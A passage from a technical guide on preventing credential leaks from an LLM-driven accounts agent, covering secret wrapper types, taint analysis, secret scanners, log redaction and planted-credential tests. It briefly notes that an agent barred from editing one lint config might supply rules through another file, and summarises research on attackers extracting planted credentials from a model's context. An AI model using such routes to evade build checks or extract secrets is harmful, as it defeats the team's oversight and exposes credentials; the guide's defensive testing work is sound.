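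The build can enforce part of this by checking proposed code against the rules from the main branch instead of the proposal's own copy. It should also name the configuration file because, according to Import Linter's *Configure*, the tool otherwise looks for its settings in any of three files. An agent barred from editing `.importlinter` might then still be able to supply different rules in `setup.cfg`.

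## Secret types, data-flow analysis and secret scanners

Suppose the accounts agent also has to convert invoices into dollars and gets its exchange rates from FRED, which takes its key as part of the web address. The team has changed `vault` so that it returns each key inside a wrapper, an object that prints as a row of asterisks. A developer writes this connector:

```python
# connectors/rates.py (part)
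def get_rate(handle, series):
    key = vault.get(handle)      # a SecretStr
    log.info("fetching %s with %s", series, key)
    reply = requests.get(
        RATES_URL,
        params={"api_key": key.get_secret_value(), "series_id": series},
        timeout=10,
    )
    log.info("fetched %s", reply.url)
    return reply.json()
```

The first log line prints the asterisks, but the second prints the full address, including the key. The function could just as easily have put that address in an exception or its return value.

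The import check passes because `connectors` may import `vault`, and the check doesn't track what happens to the key afterwards. Wrapper types, taint analysis and secret scanners each catch some such faults, and log redaction can hide some of the rest.

### Wrapper types

`SecretStr` is a type in Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. It is for values that should not be visible in logs or tracebacks, according to Pydantic's *Secret Types*. The object stores the real string but defines its own printed form, so a log call, a print statement or a debugger displays a mask instead. Code has to call `get_secret_value()` to get the string.

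Forgetting that call is harmless, because `f"Bearer {key}"` would produce "Bearer" and ten asterisks, the service would reject the request, and the developer would notice at the first test. The wrapper also masks `key` in error reports that record local variables.

The protection ends when the code calls `get_secret_value()`, which returns an ordinary string. Joining that string to other text produces another ordinary string. In `get_rate`, the parameter dictionary, the address and the request object all contain the plain key. Robot Framework, a tool for automated testing, has a similar type, and its *Source code for robot.utils.secret* warns that the value may end up in a log if code passes it on.

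Converting an object to JSON can also remove the mask. An example from Pydantic adds a function that reveals the password during this conversion. Printing the object still shows asterisks, but the JSON contains the password. A team might need this to save its settings, and someone might later write the same JSON to a debug log.

Rust's `secrecy` library is stricter. It makes access to the value explicit and wipes the value from memory when the program is done with it, according to Docs.rs' *Crate secrecy*. Docs.rs' *secrecy 0.10.3* explains that the wrapper can't be converted to formats such as JSON unless a developer marks the type as safe to convert. Code that tries to convert an unmarked secret doesn't compile. But a Rust program that puts the revealed value in a web address has the same problem as `get_rate`.

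For a build-time guard, the most useful feature of a wrapper is that code has to call a named method to reveal the secret. A linter can reject `get_secret_value` everywhere outside `connectors`. Within `connectors`, the team can allow the call in only one function, which attaches the key, sends the request and returns the decoded body. `get_rate` would then never have the plain key or the `reply` object, and a reviewer would have one function to read closely instead of one for each service.

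### A type that contains only a name

A wrapper does not have to contain the secret. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a programming language for agents in which a program requests access to a service and receives an `Identity` value that contains only the provider's name, such as "stripe". When the program uses this value to make a web request, the virtual machine that runs Turn programs reads the real token from an environment variable and adds it to the request's header. The language provides no way to convert an `Identity` to text or JSON.

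This is the handle from the accounts agent, but the language enforces what the team sets up only through its packages. A Turn version of `get_rate` could not print the key by printing its variables, because none of them would contain it.

Kizito reports four tests of this design, and all of them passed:

- **Display.** Printing the value gives `<identity stripe>`, not the token.
- **Heap.** The program's memory holds the provider's name and not the secret.
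- **Certainty.** The value never carries the confidence score that Turn attaches to a model's answers.
- **Independence.** Two requests for the same provider produce separate values with no shared state.

The first two tests confirm that an object built to contain a name contains one, and the third has little to do with leaks. Kizito sets out to evaluate whether the protection holds against a hostile program, but none of the four tests is described as running one. The virtual machine handles the real token during a live request, and none of the tests is described as making one, so they don't show what happens if a service repeats the token in its reply or an error message includes the request.

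The tokens are in environment variables, and Turn's standard library has a module that reads these variables for programs with the right permission. None of the four tests tries to read a token that way, though this also deserves a test. Kizito designed the language and ran the tests, so they are best understood as checks that the code does what its designer intended, and the case for the design rests on its structure.

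### Taint analysis

Taint analysis checks whether a value from a given source can reach a given sink. A static analyser does this by reading the code. It marks every value that comes from a source and carries the mark through each assignment, function argument and string operation. It removes the mark at a sanitiser, a step that makes the value safe, and reports a fault if a marked value reaches a sink.

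For the accounts agent, the natural source is `get_secret_value()`, because plain credentials first appear there. The sinks are log calls, exceptions, file writes, results that the gateway returns to `agent`, and request bodies sent to the model provider. The function `code_for` is a sanitiser because it turns any exception into one of five fixed codes.

Some tools come with such a rule for logs. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, has one for Python. Its *Module CleartextLoggingCustomizations* lists default sources, sinks and sanitisers, and lets teams add their own. The accounts team should add its reveal function, because a general rule can't identify which of a program's own functions return credentials.

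An analysis can follow values within one function (local analysis) or across function calls (global analysis). The difference matters as soon as a developer tidies the code:

```python
def rate_params(handle, series):
    key = vault.get(handle).get_secret_value()
    return {"api_key": key, "series_id": series}

def get_rate(handle, series):
    params = rate_params(handle, series)
    log.debug("request: %s", params)
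    ...
```

A local analysis misses the leak because it finds the credential only in `rate_params` and the log call only in `get_rate`. A global analysis reports the leak because it follows the returned dictionary from one function to the other. CodeQL's rule for logs uses global analysis, according to CodeQL's *Module CleartextLoggingQuery*.

A rule can also ignore data flow. Semgrep, another code checker, has a rule called *python-logger-credential-disclosure* that looks for calls such as `logger.info` whose message template contains a phrase like "api key". The rule is quick to run and easy to understand, but it checks only the template's wording, not the value being logged. It would miss both leaks from the exchange-rate connector, whose templates are "fetched %s" and "request: %s", and would probably flag the harmless message "API key rotated".

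Global analysis can also miss data flows because it depends on a call graph, and DyPyBench showed how incomplete call graphs can be for Python. The gateway chooses its connector with a dictionary lookup, `CONNECTORS[action]`, so an analysis that can't resolve the lookup will miss flows between the connector and the model.

The tool also needs a description of every library. To catch `log.info("fetched %s", reply.url)`, it needs a rule that `requests` copies the parameters into `reply.url`. The reply's body is harder to describe, because its contents depend on the service's code and can't be determined by analysing the agent's. If the tool treats every body as possibly containing the key, it will report every exchange rate as a leak, but if it treats every body as safe, it will miss a service that does repeat the key.

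CodeQL's ratings of its rules for finding secrets in logs vary by language. The Ruby rule, *Clear-text logging of sensitive information*, is rated high precision and is in the standard set of checks. The Java rule, *Insertion of sensitive information into log files*, is rated medium precision and is only in the extended sets. A Java team that turns on the standard checks may therefore wrongly assume they include a check for secrets in logs.

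### Indirect flows

A program can reveal something about a credential without copying any of it:

```python
if key.get_secret_value().startswith("live_"):
    log.info("using the live account")
```

The log line is a fixed string, so an analysis that follows only copied and joined values misses the leak, even though anyone who reads the log learns how the key begins. This is an indirect flow, because the secret determines which branch runs and therefore what the program outputs.

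A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so the answers to 14 well-chosen questions are enough to identify it (2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384). A random 128-bit key would take at least 128 answers, so one branch that depends on the key does little harm. But a loop that compares the key character by character and logs each result could reveal all of it.

The strictest rule, known as noninterference, requires that the program's visible output be the same whatever the secret is. For any two keys *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>,

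output(*k*<sub>1</sub>) = output(*k*<sub>2</sub>).

The accounts agent breaks this rule in normal use, because it returns invoices when its key is valid and `service_failed` when the key has expired. Any program that uses a credential has to reveal whether the credential works. An analysis that followed every branch would therefore report this ordinary behaviour as a leak, so practical taint tools usually leave out indirect flows. This is reasonable for API keys, since accidental leaks nearly always copy the whole key.

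### Marking values while the program runs

React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, has an experimental function that lets a developer register a key at run time. React then raises an error if server code tries to pass that key to code in the browser. It compares actual values, so it needs no call graph or description of libraries. In an example from Next.js' *taint*, a developer copies the key into a variable called `version` by mistake, and React still blocks the key.

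The mark doesn't survive changes to the value. If the developer writes `version::${key}`, the browser receives the key with `version::` in front of it. React's *experimental_taintUniqueValue* lists other operations that remove the mark, including converting the key to upper case, encoding it in base64 (a common way to write data as plain text) and extracting part of it. `get_rate` joins the key to an address, so a check of this kind would not have caught its log line. A static analysis can follow the key through that step if it includes a model of how `requests` works.

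Marks on whole objects are also fragile, because they apply to one object in memory and not to its copies. Next.js can mark `process.env`, which contains all the environment variables, but code that reads one variable from it gets an unmarked string.

The check can itself cause an indirect flow. React's documentation warns against marking short values such as PINs. If a page sends a value from the request back to the browser, an attacker can try each PIN in turn until the correct one causes an error. For a four-digit PIN, this takes at most 10,000 requests.

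React's documentation says that marking protects only against simple mistakes, and recommends adding it to an import boundary to catch a value that someone passes along in a later change. The accounts agent does a similar last check when it searches each request body for the provider's key, though this search would also catch the key inside a longer string.

### Secret scanners

A secret scanner reads files and reports text that looks like a credential. It has two main methods. One is a list of patterns for known formats, such as a fixed prefix followed by 40 letters and digits. The other is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

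*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of the string made up of the character *c*. Random keys tend to score high, but so do some ordinary phrases. In an example from Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, a random-looking string of 47 characters and the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" both score about 4.1 bits per character.

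Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories with 15,084 labelled secrets, 4,457 of them distinct. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. The table shows six of the nine scanners.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall, every occurrence | Recall, distinct secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
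| GitHub | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| Commercial X (unnamed vendor) | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 0.3% | not measured | 67% |

No scanner did well on both measures, and the scanners differed in what they found. Gitleaks found 85% of the distinct passwords, compared with 17% for TruffleHog, but only 41% of the database and server addresses, compared with 98% for TruffleHog. These figures are now out of date, and even when they were new they may have overstated how well these two tools performed. *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out that SecretBench's creators used TruffleHog and Gitleaks to assemble it, so secrets that both tools missed were less likely to be included. Data-flow analysis found 86 more secrets.

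More recent tests show how much a scanner's results depend on the text around a key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated fake keys of ten types and placed them in settings files, function calls, lists and web addresses. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of the keys, depending on how Mishra built them, and TruffleHog found 60%. Each scanner found either all the keys of a type or none, so these percentages are in effect counts of key types. Mishra, who wrote the third scanner tested, does not rank the scanners on the basis of only ten types.

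For six of the nine types that Gitleaks recognised, its patterns required a quotation mark, a space or one of a few other characters after the key, so it missed keys followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an `&`. `get_rate` logs an address in which `&` comes straight after the key, and Mishra notes that keys often leak in this form. TruffleHog did not have this weakness, but it detected an AWS key only when the matching secret key was nearby.

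Scanning the source code also misses credentials that the build adds. A build may replace the name of a setting with its value, so the finished program contains a key that was never in the repository. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation and found that 113 of them sent live credentials to visitors. Nine scanners then searched the JavaScript from those applications, which contained 194 known credentials. TruffleHog's precision was 89.9%, but its recall was 36.6%. SecretFinder had similar recall but raised 1,402 false alarms, mainly because finished JavaScript contains many file fingerprints and identifiers that resemble keys. Twenty-seven of the credentials were missed by all nine scanners.

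Gorijala's own tool, SecretSifter, did best, with 77.8% recall and 86.3% precision. Gorijala states that its rules were finished before the benchmark existed. However, *SecretSifter* (2026), a later paper on the tool, acknowledges that its developers knew which types of credential this environment contained when they wrote several of the rules. Two of those types account for 91 of the 194 credentials in the first benchmark, and the other scanners found almost none of them. The tool's lead therefore shows mostly that rules written for an organisation's own credentials work well there. TruffleHog's results support this. Adding six rules raised its recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 credentials. The accounts team should likewise write a pattern for each kind of key in `vault` and test it with different characters before and after the key.

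These studies don't measure scanning of container images, which package a program with the system files it needs. An image consists of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer leaves it in the earlier one. If a build copies in a `.env` file and removes it in a later step, anyone with the image can still recover it. A scanner has to read every layer, the image's saved environment variables and its build history.

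Language models can also search for secrets, with mixed results. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) ran three models locally on 224 files. A substantial share of the models' findings were false, including reports that standard-library constants such as `calendar.MONDAY` were hard-coded secrets. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 84.7% precision and 85.6% recall on Gorijala's benchmark, but it had helped build the list of correct answers, so those figures are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

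The source of `get_rate` contains no key for a scanner to find, though a scanner might recognise the key later in the log. It would be less likely to recognise a password that is an ordinary word, like those in saved agent commands. Searching for a value the team already knows is much more reliable, and planted-leak tests depend on this.

### Log redaction

Redaction replaces credentials in a log message before the program writes it. *CWE-532*, part of the Open Source Security Foundation's guide to secure Python, does this with a filter that masks whatever follows `password=`. The guide notes that if a module writes `pass=` or `pass:` instead, the password goes into the log. The filter also would not mask the key after `api_key=` in the exchange-rate connector's address.

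A logging filter in Python can miss secrets in two ways. A filter attached to one logger doesn't apply to messages passed up from its child loggers, so the team has to attach it to the handlers, the objects that write the output. A filter that edits only the message also leaves the stack trace unchanged, because Python adds the trace later. If `get_rate` fails and someone logs the exception with its trace, the address can appear there in full.

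Redacting known values is better than redacting by name. `vault` could provide a function that replaces any stored credential in a piece of text, and `app` could pass that function to the logging code, which would never handle the credentials directly. The function should also look for each credential's URL-encoded and base64 forms. Redacting by value works badly for weak passwords. If the database password were "march", every mention of the month would turn into asterisks, and a reader could soon work out the password.

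Redaction is the last layer because it acts only after a credential has reached a log call, and it doesn't cover print statements, error reports or the prompt. It can also hide the bug that sent the credential to the log, so the filter should record where in the code it masked something, and any such record should fail a test build.

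## Planted-leak tests

A planted-leak test puts false credentials into `vault`, runs the agent, and searches everything it writes or sends for copies. Because the team chose the values, a match is almost certainly a leak. The test runs the connector, so it can catch the key that `get_rate` logs without the description of the `requests` library that static analysis needs. Chen and colleagues used marked false credentials in the same way to trace leaks from published skills.

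### Credentials, fakes and paths

The accounts agent's `vault` has five slots: the billing token, the FRED key, the mail password, the database password and the model provider's key. Each slot gets its own planted credential:

```python
import secrets

SLOTS = ("billing_readonly", "fred", "mail", "database", "model_provider")

def plant(slot):
    tail = '&"+' if slot in ("mail", "database") else ""
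    return f"PLANT{SLOTS.index(slot)}" + secrets.token_hex(16) + tail
```

The digit after `PLANT` identifies the slot, and the 32 random characters make an accidental match practically impossible. Each run uses a new value, so a file left over from an earlier test can't cause a hit. *Plant a canary token to detect system-prompt leaks*, a guide to the chatbot testing tool pytest-wardenbot, describes a similar random token with a prefix that is easy to find in logs. The two passwords end in punctuation because real passwords often contain it, and a log filter that searches for the plain password may miss its URL-encoded form.

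The test then replaces each outside service with a fake, a small web server on the same machine, and changes constants such as `INVOICES_URL` to point to it. It also replaces the real database with a throwaway one. It leaves the connectors and their libraries unchanged because it is checking them for leaks. If the test replaced `list_invoices` with a function that returned invented invoices, it could not find a leak in `list_invoices`. The test blocks all other network connections, so a call to a service that the team forgot to replace causes an error instead of a real request.

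The fake model provider follows a fixed script. It requests March's invoices, then an exchange rate, and so on until the agent has used every connector. This makes failures repeatable, which they would not be with a real model.

Most of the interesting leaks happen when something goes wrong, so the fakes need to fail in several ways:

| Path | What happens | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The service returns valid data | A debug log or cache that includes the request |
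| Refused login | The service returns status 401 and repeats the token in its reply | The error text |
| Rate limit and retry | The service returns status 429, then valid data | A log line about the repeated request |
| Timeout | The service accepts the connection but never answers | The exception or its log entry |
| Malformed reply | The service returns half of a JSON object | A parser error that includes the reply |
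| Redirect | The service sends the connector to another server | A header that goes to the wrong server |
| Echo | The service returns valid data and the request's headers | The result that goes to the model |
| Crash | An exception that the gateway doesn't catch stops the program in mid-request | Local variables in the error report |

Several of these are known ways for a secret to get into text that the developer doesn't control. *Redacting the secret you didn't know was in the string* describes a service that repeats the token in a 401 reply and a library that prints a whole request with its headers. The redirect is easy to overlook because `requests` removes the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to another host, but keeps custom headers such as `X-API-Key`.

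### Capturing and searching

The test needs a complete copy of what reaches each sink, including some text that a developer would not normally see.

| Capture | How to get all of it |
|---|---|
| Logs | Set the program's main logger to its most verbose level and record the formatted lines |
| Standard output and standard error | Capture them at the operating-system level, so that output from subprocesses is included |
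| Exceptions | Print each one that leaves the gateway, with its stack trace and all earlier exceptions attached to it |
| Error reports | Send them to a fake error tracker and decompress them before searching |
| Files | List every file with a hash of its contents before the run, then search those that are new or different afterwards |
| Requests to the model provider | Record each complete body, including the tool schemas and earlier results |

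Python's `raise ... from None` hides an earlier exception from the printed trace but leaves it attached to the new one, where an error tracker could find it. The test therefore follows the attributes `__cause__` and `__context__`. The file search should cover temporary folders and the user's home folder as well as the project.

The main test is short if a helper object, here called `rig`, starts the fakes, runs the agent and collects the captures:

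```python
import pytest

PATHS = ("success", "refused", "rate_limit", "timeout",
         "malformed", "redirect", "echo", "crash")
CASES = [(s, p) for s in SLOTS for p in PATHS
         if s != "database" or p in ("success", "refused", "timeout", "crash")]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("slot,path", CASES)
def test_planted_credentials_stay_inside(slot, path, rig):
    planted = {name: plant(name) for name in SLOTS}
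    captures = rig.run(planted, slot, path)
    assert slot in rig.fetched, "the agent never used this credential"
    hits = [f"{name} in {sink}"
            for name, value in planted.items()
            for sink, text in captures.items()
            if any(form in text for form in forms(value))]
    assert not hits, hits
```

A hit fails the build with a message such as `fred in logs`, which names the slot and the sink. The first assertion prevents the test from passing only because a key was never fetched. For example, if a change to the script stopped the agent from asking for an exchange rate, nothing would fetch the FRED key, so it would not appear in any sink.

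The four web services each have eight paths and the database has four, so there are 36 runs. Each run produces six captures, and the test searches each capture for all five credentials, because a failed billing call could expose the mail password. With up to eight encoded forms of each credential, there are at most 36 × 6 × 5 × 8 = 8,640 searches, which take very little time. Waiting for timeouts takes longer unless the test shortens them. Testing every pair of failures in two different web services would add 6 × 7 × 7 = 294 runs, which may be too slow to run on every change but is reasonable overnight.

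The exchange-rate connector would fail the test on the success path even if the team had deleted both of its log lines. `urllib3`, the library that `requests` uses to send requests, logs each request's path and parameters, including the FRED key, at debug level. The team can fix this by setting a higher level on the `urllib3` logger, which still applies when the rest of the program logs everything. The crash path would probably fail too. A wrapper masks the variable `key`, but functions inside `requests` hold the finished headers in ordinary local variables, so the error tracker must not collect local variables.

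The team should run the test with log redaction off, or treat every masked credential as a hit.

Some early hits will come from mistakes in the test. In *Hardening redaction in my pi*, Spence describes using uniquely marked fake secrets to run a similar test on a coding agent. The mildest prompt, which asked the agent to summarise a settings file, produced nine hits in its replies and tool results. Some came from bugs in the test program, but others came from real gaps in redaction, including the filter's failure to redact AWS secret keys.

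### Finding encoded copies

The function `forms` returns a credential and the encoded versions of it that are most likely to appear:

```python
import base64, json
from urllib.parse import quote

def forms(value):
    raw = value.encode()
    found = {value, quote(value, safe=""), json.dumps(value)[1:-1],
             raw.hex(), raw.hex().upper()}
    for pad, skip in ((0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 3)):
        text = base64.b64encode(b"X" * pad + raw).decode().rstrip("=")
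        if (pad + len(raw)) % 3:
            text = text[:-1]
        found.add(text[skip:])
    return found
```

URL encoding turns `&` into `%26`, and JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark. Neither changes letters or digits, so these forms matter only for the two passwords. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two digits, in lower or upper case.

Base64 is harder because the encoded text of a credential depends on its position in the longer string. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and writes them as four characters of six bits each. HTTP Basic authentication encodes a user name, a colon and a password together, so the length of the user name determines where the password falls within these groups. Suppose the password is `foobar`:

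| Text before encoding | After encoding | Part that depends only on the password |
|---|---|---|
| `al:foobar` | `YWw6Zm9vYmFy` | `Zm9vYmFy` |
| `amy:foobar` | `YW15OmZvb2Jhcg==` | `Zvb2Jhc` |
| `mary:foobar` | `bWFyeTpmb29iYXI=` | `mb29iYX` |

Encoding the password alone gives `Zm9vYmFy`, which appears only in the first row. In the second row, the password starts one byte into a group, so one character combines bits from the colon and the letter "f". The last letter's final bits also share a character with whatever follows, so the search has to leave out both of these characters.

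A longer user name only repeats one of these three alignments, so three patterns are enough. YARA-X, a tool that searches files for patterns, generates them by encoding the value after zero, one and two filler characters, then removing the characters that neighbouring text could affect. `forms` does the same. `forms` would still miss URL-safe base64, which replaces two of the standard symbols, and encoded text that contains line breaks.

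Streaming can also hide a leak, because a program may record a long result in pieces. Searching 20-character pieces separately would always miss a 38-character key, so the test should join the pieces before searching. If each piece has its own JSON record, the test must extract the text first, or the punctuation between pieces will break up the key. A program that can't keep the whole stream in memory can carry the last 37 characters it has read into the next search. LangWatch's *Secrets redaction*, the documentation for a service that monitors LLM programs, states that the service finds credentials that cross the boundary between two slices.

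A log that truncates long lines may contain only part of a key. pytest-wardenbot's standard check looks for the complete token and would miss this, so its guide suggests searching for the prefix. A better method is to search for each of the 21 sequences of 12 characters in the random part of the key, which also finds a fragment without the prefix. There are about 280 trillion (16<sup>12</sup>) possible sequences, so accidental matches are not a concern.

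GitHub also looks for exact values and common encodings such as base64 when it masks secrets in build logs. In its documentation, GitHub doesn't guarantee that every secret will be masked, because a program can transform a value in many other ways.

### Short secrets and hashes

Sim, an open-source platform for running agent workflows, uses a similar search in production. When a run fetches a credential, Sim records its value. Before text goes to a model, a trace or a file, Sim replaces any exact copy of that value with the variable's name, such as `{{STRIPE_KEY}}`. An engineer reading the trace can then tell which credential was involved without seeing its value.

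Sim doesn't replace values shorter than eight characters, because short strings often appear in ordinary data. A four-digit PIN matches a random four-digit sequence one time in 10,000, so a log with 50,000 random digits would contain about five accidental copies. Sim bases the limit on length instead of entropy, which doesn't measure how often a string turns up by chance. The exact limit is a matter of judgement. The build service Buildkite uses six bytes, according to a warning message that goodspark (2023) quoted.

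In a planted-leak test, the team can usually avoid the problem by planting a long value, even if the real password is short. This doesn't work for a PIN or another secret with a fixed length.

Exact matching also misses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a value that normally can't be reversed. Some logging systems write them on purpose. Databricks adds an MD5 hash when it redacts certain credentials. Cisco AI Defense's *Redaction* describes markers that contain the value's length and a short hash, but omit the hash for short values. This exception is sensible because anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit PINs and compare the results, while a hash of a long random key doesn't help an attacker recover it.

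Sim's post describes a more extreme case, in which code prints a key one character at a time. No general method can decide whether arbitrary code will reveal a value, so Sim also records which credentials each run fetched and under whose identity. The team can use this record to see which credentials to revoke after a leak, though it doesn't prevent the leak.

The test can catch many of these leaks by running each case twice with different credentials and comparing the captures. The fakes accept both credentials, so the output should be identical. This is the noninterference rule applied to two particular runs. If one log contains `a41f` where the other contains `09c2`, something derived from the credential has reached the log, even if nobody knows how the program calculated it. The method also works for PINs. But it doubles the runs to 72, and the clock, random numbers and order of events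 must be the same in both runs, or harmless differences will look like leaks.

A credential can also reach a file in one session and a prompt in the next. To recognise such copies, Sim stores each file, table or agent memory with an encrypted record of the secrets it may contain. Sim withholds a run's outgoing data if it can't establish the data's history. Teams could lose access to their own files if the same rule applied to reading, so Sim lets runs read old stored data with no known history and notes this in an audit log. The accounts team can test this route by running two sessions in the same folder, with instructions in the second script to read whatever the first session saved.

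### Testing the checks

A broken check that always passes looks the same as a working check that finds no faults. The team can tell them apart by inserting faults on purpose and requiring the build to fail. Vercel's *Environment and Security*, a lesson on Next.js, has readers import server-only code into a browser component and watch the build fail. The component has to be part of a page, because the build drops unused files and would otherwise never reach the bad import.

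The accounts agent needs at least these three faults:

| Inserted code | Place | Check that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| `from gateway.core import format_amount` | `agent/loop.py` | Import check |
| `log.debug("key: %s", key.get_secret_value())` | Billing connector | Planted-leak test, success path |
| `return failure(str(exc))` | Gateway, in place of the fixed error code | Planted-leak test, refused login |

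The third fault shows whether the tests cover failed calls. It exposes the FRED key, which is in the URL, but not the billing key, which is in a header. A test that used only the billing service, or only successful calls, would miss it.

A short function can test one fault in a fresh copy of the repository:

```python
import subprocess

def caught(patch, check, expected, folder):
    def run(command):
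        return subprocess.run(command, cwd=folder,
                              capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert run(check).returncode == 0
    assert run(["git", "apply", patch]).returncode == 0
    result = run(check)
    return result.returncode != 0 and expected in result.stdout
```

A planted-leak test first confirms that the check passes without the fault. After inserting the fault, it looks for both a failure and the expected message, because a patch with a typing error would also make the build fail. The team should run each check separately, because if a linter stops the build at the call to `get_secret_value`, the planted-leak test never runs and the team can't tell whether it would have caught the logged key.

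The detection share is the fraction of inserted faults that the checks catch, so catching 17 of 20 gives 85%. It covers only the faults that the team thought of, which are probably easier to catch than the ones it didn't. Catching every fault in a small set is also weak evidence. Even if the three faults above were a random sample of developers' mistakes, checks that catch only 37% of mistakes would catch all three about one time in twenty, since 0.37<sup>3</sup> is about 0.05. The list of faults is more useful than the percentage, and the team should add to it whenever a real leak gets past the checks.

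Inserted faults can also reveal that a check no longer applies to anything. Suppose the team renames `vault` to `keystore` but forgets to update the rule. A developer then imports `keystore` in the model-facing layer:

```python
imports = {"agent.loop": ["keystore"], "keystore": []}
find_chain(imports, ["agent.loop"], {"vault"})   # returns None
```

The search looks for a module called `vault`, finds none, and passes. The command that checks which packages have loaded when the agent starts would miss it for the same reason. Three lines prevent this, provided that the graph has an entry for every module:

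```python
missing = forbidden - set(imports)
if missing:
    raise ValueError(f"the rule names unknown modules: {missing}")
```

Other tools have had similar trouble. ArchUnit's *Interface ArchRule* warns that a rule about a package that doesn't exist will always pass. According to ArchUnit's release notes, a later change made such rules fail by default, but the new check covers only the classes the rule applies to. If a rule forbids classes in `agent` from using `vault`, renaming `agent` makes the rule fail, but renaming `vault` does not, because the classes in `agent` still exist. Import Linter reports a layers contract as broken if one of its listed layers doesn't exist.

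A rule with correct names can still check less than it appears to. Import Linter fixed a bug of this kind in version 1.12.0, in September 2023. If a contract forbade `agent` from importing `vault` but allowed indirect imports, Import Linter checked only those two modules and not the modules inside them, so it would have missed an import of `vault` in `agent.loop`. The forbidden import in the table would have exposed the bug.

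The list of slots can go out of date too. One more assertion can compare `SLOTS` with the names in the real `vault`, so that adding a sixth credential fails the build until someone writes tests for it.

### Runs with a live model

A scripted model makes only the calls in its script, while a live model may call tools in an unusual order, send strange arguments or retry a failed call ten times. Any of these could reach code that the script never runs. Because a live model's results vary between runs, the team has to repeat the test and estimate how often a leak could occur.

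Let *p* be the probability that one run leaks. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* runs are clean is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce *n* clean runs only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%, so an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month could still leak a credential 100 times a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If a run leaks and the team fixes the fault, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested different code. The team should also change the planted credentials, since the old ones may now be in the provider's records or the team's own logs. pytest-wardenbot's guide recommends treating a leaked token like a leaked password.

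Test runs are often not independent. If a team runs ten prompts thirty times each and leaks depend entirely on the prompt, those 300 runs contain no more information than ten, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26%. Runs that share a cache, a memory file or the same invoices are also likely to succeed or fail together. The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test and to the same version of the model, so a provider's update can make it out of date. It is also weak evidence about leaks under attack, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

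### Planted credentials in the model's context

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies planted credentials in agents whose models can read them. The prototype puts false credentials in the model's context and raises an alarm if one appears in its output. An attacker who could recognise the false credentials would avoid them, so Chauhan and Revankar generate them from counts of how often one character follows another in real credentials. They add random noise to the counts to limit how much any single real credential influences the false ones.

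If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* planted ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the probability of detection is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the probability that the detector misses a planted credential in the output. With one real credential, four planted ones and a 1% miss rate, that is about 79%. If the attacker can tell which credential a tool actually uses, detection may fall to zero. In the accounts agent's test, every credential is planted, so the fraction is 1 and only the detector's miss rate matters. A production system can't get that advantage because it needs its real credentials.

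The detector scores each output and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Chauhan and Revankar set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses scores from ordinary outputs. To allow at most 1% false alarms with 999 ordinary outputs, the standard method uses the 990th lowest score as the threshold. This works if future outputs resemble the ones used for calibration. On a small set of scenarios, calibration raised the share of ordinary outputs that cause no alarm (the coverage) from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. Precision and recall were both 100% with and without calibration, so the set was too easy to show whether calibration improves detection.

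Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a build-time guard. The accounts agent's test searches 216 captures, so a detector with that rate would produce about two false alarms per build. The exact search has no threshold and almost no false alarms, which suits a check that blocks merges. A calibrated detector is better for monitoring, where someone can review an alarm and approximate copies matter more.

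Text search performed much worse against varied attacks. In a single-turn test drawn from public attack collections, searching for planted credentials detected 30% of attacks, with no false alarms. The complete prototype, which also examines the model's internal calculations before the model writes anything, detected 94%, with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. Like the full version of PRISM, the complete prototype needs access to the model's internals.

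The researchers also wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns in which an attacker extracts a credential a little at a time. Planted credentials alone caught 6% of them, while a running estimate of how much the conversation had revealed caught 90%. Chauhan and Revankar describe these results as preliminary because the set is small and they wrote it themselves.

Their prototype checks text but not tool-call arguments, an omission they call a severe blind spot. The accounts agent's test covers part of this gap, because each request to the fake provider includes the earlier tool calls. But the last call before a crash may never appear in a later request, so `rig` should also record the arguments that the gateway receives.

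### Paths that the test leaves out

Even a thorough test covers only the paths it runs. The eight paths include a service that accepts a connection and never answers, but not one that refuses the connection. When a service never answers, the exception message from `requests` contains only the host and port, but when the connection is refused, it also contains the request's path and parameters, including the FRED key. A test suite that covers only the first case could pass even if the code leaked a key every time the service was down.

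A coverage tool, which records the lines of code that run during a test, can find some of these gaps. If no test runs the part of a connector that handles an expired certificate, the team can add one. But the connection error above comes from code inside a library, so the tests may run every line of the team's own code without triggering it. Results also depend on settings, so the test should use the production configuration wherever possible. It should also run again after every library upgrade.

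Planted-leak tests can miss hostile code, because a library that an attacker has tampered with could recognise the fake servers and do nothing suspicious until it runs in production. Probes of a running vault are more useful here because they test whether code inside the agent can obtain a credential at all.

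## Moving the secret store to another process, and probing the result

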